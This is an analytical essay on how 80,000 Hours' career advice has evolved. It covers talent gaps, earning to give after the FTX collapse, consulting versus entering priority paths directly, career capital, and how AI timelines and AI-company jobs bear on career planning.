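80,000 Hours began talking about "talent gaps" partly to show that effective altruism needed more than donors. Many capable graduates concluded that effective altruism organisations would be keen to hire them, then found the jobs extremely competitive. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job* explains how the advice contributed to this. A soon-to-be staff member wrote it in 2019, after one such applicant's story drew a lot of attention.

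The organisations did have gaps, but for specific skills that even very able people can lack. Todd had made this point in a November 2018 article, which proposed the term "skill bottlenecks" instead, but by then the confusion was widespread. 80,000 Hours also knew most about organisations inside the community, so it featured their jobs more often, even when there were better ones elsewhere.

80,000 Hours advised disappointed applicants to look more widely, particularly in government, academia and ordinary non-profits, and to spend time building a specific skill where necessary. The 2019 article also argued against ranking all careers in one list from best to worst. Each person has their own list, which contains only the options open to them, and there's no reason to feel bad about missing a job that was never on it. 80,000 Hours expanded its job board to almost 300 positions, mostly by adding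 jobs outside the community.

This is sensible but doesn't fully answer the complaint, because telling people which skills are scarce helps only if they can acquire them in time. 80,000 Hours also admitted that it should have been more sceptical of its own survey of what organisations needed. For example, it had thought too little about how much senior staff time new recruits take up. The correction also led some readers who had never associated effective altruism with bankers to mistakenly think that earning to give was bad for almost everyone.

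### Which jobs moved up and down

AI policy rose the most. 80,000 Hours had started promoting it early, perhaps too early, because people in the field hadn't yet agreed on how to describe the work. By November 2019 it was at the top of the priority paths, and Todd thought government and policy jobs were still the ones his readers most neglected. Many readers wrongly believed they needed a policy degree or great social skills. In May 2026 he told Qureshi there was still a huge need for people in policy and government.

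Todd ranked operations work a little lower in 2019, after readers and outsiders had filled many of the open posts. Open Philanthropy, for example, had hired the chief operating officer of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. But Todd also warned that demand would rise as the field grew, because organisations need roughly one operations person for every five or ten staff. In 2026 he said that many organisations in 80,000 Hours' surveys were naming operations, including management, accounting and hiring, as a bottleneck, so a reader who gave up on the path in 2019 because of the lower ranking would have made a mistake.

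Todd recommended advocacy in his first lecture, but 80,000 Hours left it out of its main categories in 2019. He thought it was difficult to do well and easy to do harmfully, since a bad first impression is hard to undo. You can also ask millions of people to give 1% of their income to fight malaria, but it wasn't obvious what to ask them to do about AI safety. When Wiblin pointed out that they were doing something like advocacy at that moment, Todd replied that five-hour podcasts about philosophy hardly counted as mass outreach.

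By May 2026 Todd was calling communications a "huge bottleneck" and wanted people to spread the word, handle the press or write independently. Communications is broader than mass advocacy, so this isn't a complete reversal. But by then 80,000 Hours had made a film with millions of views, a much broader form of outreach than niche podcasts. The old worry about first impressions presumably matters less now that so many people have already formed one, though Todd didn't give this as his reason.

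### Sam Bankman-Fried, and earning to give since

For several years, 80,000 Hours' best-known example of earning to give was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated goal of giving his fortune away. 80,000 Hours featured him on its website and interviewed him on its podcast. In November 2022 FTX collapsed, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. 80,000 Hours said it deeply regretted promoting him, removed most references to him and changed how it vets such stories. He had also donated to 80,000 Hours early in his career, and FTX had funded its parent group.

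The 2011 comments included a joke that the argument for earning to give could lead to working as a hit man. 80,000 Hours now recommends earning to give only in jobs that are neutral or good for society, and says that doing harm for the greater good is almost never a good idea, even if the donations seem to outweigh the harm. It worries mainly that people on ordinary professional salaries will lose interest in giving, and suggests that they make a public pledge and have friends who also donate. Its concern for people trying to become extremely rich is that power corrupts, so it recommends strong-willed advisers, proper corporate governance and letting others help decide where the money goes.

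80,000 Hours says it is unsure how much to recommend the more ambitious version of earning to give, even though most of the path's potential impact is there, because it also thinks that one very rich donor could do more good than everyone else who is earning to give combined.

As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours still held that earning to give isn't typically the best option but that many people should consider it, for instance if they suit a well-paid job or can't find good direct work. It suggests asking an organisation you admire whether it would rather hire you or receive, say, $30,000 a year from you. At Google, Kaufman could give away $125,000 a year, enough to pay nearly two non-profit chief executives at the salaries of the time. He left in 2022 to help build a system that looks for new pandemics in wastewater, and he now expects to do most of his good through that work.

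However, this advice may be out of date. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* lists the article as last updated in 2023, before the organisation shifted its focus to AGI and before the largest increases in funding. When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that shift, its priorities for the year included connecting people with jobs in the field, but none concerned donations.

Much more philanthropic money may be coming. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and the company was worth $380 billion in February 2026. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37–100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies go public. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, a 2026 post, therefore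 advises against earning to give and recommends joining or founding new organisations that can use the money. It also recommends that people with savings donate them soon, before others fund the best opportunities. This advice undercuts one of Todd's arguments from 2019, that a donor who sees nothing good to fund can always save the money for later.

Earning to give still looks best in global health, where it started. 80,000 Hours estimates that a typical graduate could save about 40 lives over a career, without changing jobs, by giving 10% of their income to the Against Malaria Foundation.

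## Building credentials first or entering the field at once

Few people have much impact in their first job, so someone who has chosen direct work still has to decide how to spend the early years. The 2016 career guide recommended building career capital, preferably the flexible kind that helps in many careers. In the guide's book edition, 80,000 Hours (2017) warned that people early in their careers often make the mistakes of ignoring opportunities to invest in themselves and not building flexible career capital.

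The argument for flexibility, as Effective Altruism Concepts' *Career capital* summarises it, was that the less sure you are about your future career, the more you need skills and connections useful in a wide variety of jobs. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our advice in three minutes*, this led many of the people the organisation advised to think more seriously about consulting and software engineering. The organisation singled out programming because several members had gone from very little experience to jobs paying $100,000 a year in under six months.

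### An admission and a long delay

By December 2017, 80,000 Hours thought this had gone wrong. Some engaged readers were focusing on consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups, which it thought were rarely the best early jobs for someone working on its top problems. It thought most people should instead enter a priority path directly, or perhaps go to graduate school. Skills specific to a problem are usually more useful in those paths than general ones, and many jobs with an immediate impact build good career capital anyway. In some fields, a year of work now also seemed much more valuable than a year of work later, which counts against long preparation.

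80,000 Hours called this a misunderstanding, but it also admitted that it had emphasized flexibility too much, and the second explanation seems closer to the truth. Its career ranking had put consulting and technology entrepreneurship at the top, and its career quiz still rated them highly, so readers who chose those jobs were following its advice fairly accurately.

80,000 Hours planned to publish a clarification in January 2018 and rewrite the guide's page later that year. It drafted two major articles but published neither because Todd was short of writing time, so the old advice stayed up. It eventually put a note at the top of the page and admitted that it should have done so a year earlier. The delay happened because the organisation had hundreds of pages of old content and the equivalent of one full-time person for all its writing, but anyone who chose a first job in 2018 based on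 that page had no way of knowing that 80,000 Hours no longer agreed with it. *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)*, the organisation's old consulting review, now has a similar note saying that the review makes the case for consulting sound stronger than it is for many people.

### Why consulting no longer looked like the best start

The full revision came in 2019, in 80,000 Hours' *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths, policy, startups*. It still rates consulting as a good option, but estimates that someone with an offer from a top firm has at least a 65% chance of finding something better through a wider search. The most valuable long-term jobs usually require knowledge of a particular problem, while consultants learn about whatever their clients do. For example, 80,000 Hours knew people who, as consultants, had learned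 about IT systems at Japanese banks and about sewage companies.

The alternatives build general skills too. A research assistant at a think tank learns to do research, gains some prestige, and gets to know an area of policy and the people in it. A master's degree in machine learning is often the best preparation for AI safety or AI policy, and it is still useful to someone who later gives up on both. Todd described people who could have gone straight to a top think tank on AI policy but were wondering whether to work first at PwC, a large accounting and consulting firm. He thought they should go into policy, even if all they cared about was career capital.

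The article also compares consulting with working at a good non-profit, which people often consider the worst of the direct routes for career capital. Consulting is clearly better only for savings. New consultants, for example, rarely manage anyone in their first few years, while junior non-profit staff often manage volunteers or freelancers early on.

Todd gave the example of someone choosing between consulting and becoming a magician, with a realistic chance of a major television show in India. 80,000 Hours found magic more exciting because it would be a more unusual achievement, and the person would learn about the media and build an audience in a very important country. A magician without a television show has much less to offer, so the case for magic depends on how realistic the show was.

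A corporate job is also a poor way to find out what you should do. Todd often met people who were unsure what to do in the long term and took such a job to buy time. But almost none of them expected to stay, so they weren't testing a career they might choose, and the long hours left little time to investigate others. Some left after a couple of years as uncertain as when they started. Consulting is better than law for this, since consultants at least see several industries.

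80,000 Hours still recommends consulting to some people, such as those who can't find a good alternative or are unusually well suited to it. Consulting is also more attractive for anyone working on global health, where specialised knowledge and contacts matter less.

The main evidence from actual careers is that people who went into consulting and came back seemed to end up about as senior as those who had been in non-profits the whole time, though Todd said it was hard to tell. This evidence is weak because nobody matched the two groups for ability or reported how many people were in them. The comparison also leaves out consultants who never came back and people who tried to enter the field directly and failed.

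Still, if consulting gave people a big head start, 80,000 Hours would probably have noticed some former consultants overtaking their peers. Equal seniority favours going direct, because the people who did so had done several years of useful work while the others were in consulting. The consultants had higher pay and a safer fallback, which matters more to some people than to others. Wiblin added that the non-profits couldn't hire everyone, so a corporate job might be very sensible for someone they had turned down.

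The current career guide keeps roughly this position. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?* rejects the view that prestigious firms simply waste talent, but says there are often faster routes into high-impact work. It prefers small, growing, well-run organisations, where people get promoted sooner and can see the results of their work. It also adds a new reason for caution about prestigious firms, that AI could easily replace their standard junior jobs.

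### Experience still matters a lot

None of this means that career capital is unimportant. Todd gave three pieces of evidence that people become much more productive over time:

- Top researchers often do their best work between the ages of 40 and 50, depending on the field.
- People's incomes typically more than double over their careers.
- When 80,000 Hours asked organisations in the effective altruism community to put a dollar value on recent hires, they often valued senior ones about three times as highly as junior ones, although only a few years of experience might separate them.

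Wiblin thought the effect on impact could be even larger, because someone who is twice as productive may get to direct 10 or 100 times as many resources. Skills are also more valuable to young people, who have longer to use them.

80,000 Hours' later doubts about its survey apply especially to these figures on the value of recent hires, and to those on how much more valuable work is now than later. These doubts weaken both sides of the argument, because the high value placed on work done now was one of 80,000 Hours' reasons for turning against long preparation. The factor of three also comes from comparing different people. Organisations may promote whoever was best to begin with, in which case experience explains only part of the gap.

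More importantly, this evidence doesn't favour general experience over relevant experience. A researcher who peaks at 45 has usually spent the previous 20 years doing research. So the evidence is a good reason to expect to improve, and to choose a job where you will, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to start at McKinsey.

Some people thought the community had shifted too far towards direct work. Ngo (2019), in *The career and the community*, argued that most effective altruists should spend at least their first few years building career capital, and that social pressure was pushing new graduates towards jobs at effective altruism organisations instead. He acknowledged that many of his claims were unsubstantiated. The summary of a newer edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide lists both failing to build career capital and waiting too long to have an impact among common mistakes.

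### Specialising when the advice keeps changing

Todd thought the more difficult choice was between specialised and transferable skills. Someone who becomes an expert in one narrow area of policy may be unable to use much of that expertise if they change their mind. But almost all of the highest-impact jobs eventually require some specialisation, and a community of a thousand generalists wouldn't get much done. His rule was to take the more transferable step first if you need to take two steps anyway.

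However, specialising means betting on what the world will need in five or ten years, and 80,000 Hours has often changed its mind within that time. Someone who read the guide in 2016 and then spent two years in consulting would have found that the organisation now recommended skipping consulting. Today's list of bottlenecks may not last any longer. If the advice is likely to change again, it may be sensible to build skills that will stay useful when it does, as the 2016 guide recommended.

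The best answer to this serious objection is that 80,000 Hours has changed its advice about how to enter a field more than its advice about which problems to work on. AI has been its top problem since 2016, so a person who specialised in it then would have done well under every later version of the advice. In his May 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd said that people who acted on its early call to work on AI are now often very senior in non-profits, safety teams and governments. But he was choosing an example that succeeded, and the people who tried and failed are harder to see. Specialists can also move to neighbouring jobs, as people in policy often do. That helps someone whose expertise many employers want, but does little for someone who has prepared for a handful of jobs and can't get one.

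Something like this happened to Denise, who described it in *My mistakes on the path to impact* (2020). She joined the effective altruism community in 2012, just before starting a mathematics degree in Germany. She put much of her effort into volunteering for the community and let her grades slip, because she expected to get a job at an effective altruism organisation. She also gave up political work because she thought the community didn't value it much. In 2018 she applied for about seven jobs at effective altruism organisations. She reached the last stage four times but got no job, partly because one organisation that offered her a trial couldn't provide a visa. She was unemployed or underemployed for over two years. In January 2020 she joined the British civil service as a data analyst, and she was promoted within the year.

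The first mistake she listed was failing to build broad career capital or keep her options open. She didn't blame 80,000 Hours' written advice, which had told readers to keep their options open and have backup plans. She had listened instead to the community's simplified version, that it was short of talent. She also thought that advice to take risks suited well-credentialed graduates without dependants, but she wasn't well-credentialed and had dependants. Her husband was somewhat more critical of the organisation. He thought poor or distorted versions of its advice had set her back about two years, but he praised how seriously it took such problems.

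A commenter called Michelle, probably Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours, replied that getting good grades and applying for a wide range of jobs were good rules for most people. She was sad that Denise had needed some distance from the community to broaden her search, and thought the community was doing something wrong if it made people's lives worse in this way.

Denise's story supports having a backup plan more than it supports going into consulting. Her volunteering gave her few specialised or general skills, so she hadn't really followed the revised advice either. After three and a half years in the civil service, she commented that her pay had risen by about 135% and that she expected to do most of her good through donations.

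### Trying the riskiest good option first

The old guide emphasized trying several promising careers and then choosing the best. By 2019 Todd more often recommended starting with the upside option and moving to the next one if it didn't work out.

To see why the order matters, suppose an ordinary good job does 10 units of good a year. A riskier job has a 10% chance of doing 50 units a year and a 90% chance of doing 2, for an average of 6.8. Over 30 years the ordinary job does 300 units of good, while sticking with the risky one does 204 on average. But if you can tell after two years how the risky job is going, and switch to the ordinary one if it is going badly, the average rises to about 406, because a bad result then lasts only two of the 30 years.

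This works only if the ordinary job is still available after two years, so Todd insisted on a backup plan. He also advised first ruling out anything that might do significant harm to the field, because people can't undo that by changing jobs. He expected people to become more cautious with age, since they have less time left to benefit from a discovery. People who have retired from a corporate job with plenty of savings are an exception, because they can support themselves if they fail.

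In 2019, building transferable career capital and deciding later was still a reasonable plan for someone who had no idea what to do, but it was no longer 80,000 Hours' usual recommendation.

### How the timing of AI changes the answer

All of these arguments depend on having time to use what you learn. In the example above, if only three years remained, trying the risky job first would do 27.6 units of good on average, compared with 30 for going straight to the ordinary one.

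Todd made the general point in 2019. People who worry about urgent existential risks should act sooner, because the disaster might happen before they are ready. People who think the critical period is far off should invest more in themselves. By the time he spoke to Qureshi in May 2026, he had three scenarios in mind:

- People at the leading AI companies are right, AI can do AI research by itself within a couple of years, and AGI arrives between about 2028 and 2030.
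- The same thing happens more slowly, perhaps because growth in computing power slows down, and AI starts to do its own research in the early 2030s.
- The current approach runs out or becomes too expensive, and progress levels off, possibly for several decades.

Todd described AI at the time as very good at software tasks that take several hours but still a long way from doing most jobs. He also said the length of the tasks it could do was growing perhaps as much as eightfold a year, so this description could go out of date quickly.

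For a young person, it may be better to bet on having more time, even at the risk of being too late. A student who has just started college might not graduate before 2029, and Todd guessed that someone with ten years in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. The argument for everyone planning for the shortest scenario is that the world would be least prepared and each person's work would matter most.

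He said the best year to aim for is where rising ability and falling leverage, the value of each contribution, cross. More precisely, it is the year when ability multiplied by leverage is highest, so further preparation is worthwhile as long as ability grows faster than leverage falls. If ten years of experience makes a graduate 10 times as useful, waiting is worthwhile as long as leverage falls by less than about 21% a year. If it makes them 100 times as useful, the limit is about 37%. For an established official whose influence grows by 3% a year, the limit is only about 3%, so they should nearly always act now.

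These numbers depend heavily on a guess. Todd's factor of 10 to 100 is far larger than the factor of three from the survey of employers, although it covers a longer period and a different kind of job. But it seems reasonable to conclude, as he does, that most young people should plan for a somewhat longer timeline than the shortest one, while established people can concentrate on the next few years.

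The choice is also less stark now, because people can move into AI work quickly. Todd had seen many do it within months by taking a short course, talking to people in the field and applying for jobs and fellowships. Anyone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, such as in a start-up or government. He also thought that faster change makes it more valuable to be able to learn quickly and switch paths. So some of the old case for flexibility applies again, but it now favours these abilities over a prestigious employer on a CV.

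### Whether to work at an AI company

In 2019 Todd and Wiblin recommended jobs at AI companies as a way to build career capital, even if the work had nothing to do with safety. They thought DeepMind and OpenAI would be ideal. Employees would get training like that at a start-up or consulting firm, while learning about AI and meeting people who could help them get a more useful job later. Todd also mentioned a talk by someone at DeepMind, who argued that the top AI organisations needed people for operations, communications and assistant roles.

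80,000 Hours is much more hesitant in its current guide, where it calls working at frontier companies such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI "a more difficult question". Staff there learn about the most advanced systems, can do projects that are impossible elsewhere and are paid well. But they might also speed up the risks they are worried about, and they may not share their team's aims. For most people who want experience with AI, 80,000 Hours favors start-ups that apply existing technology to important problems over those that push the frontier forward.

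It doesn't reject all such jobs. One of its success stories is Bilal Chughtai, who left a cosmology PhD after a week, taught himself machine learning and eventually joined DeepMind to study how AI models work internally. His work addresses the problem directly. The jobs Todd and Wiblin had in mind in 2019 are harder to judge, because the work isn't about safety and the main benefit comes later. Todd's rule is to exclude seriously harmful options before comparing the rest, so anyone who thinks these companies are making a catastrophe more likely shouldn't take such a job just for the experience. Short timelines further weaken the 2019 argument, because there may be little time left to use that experience anywhere else.
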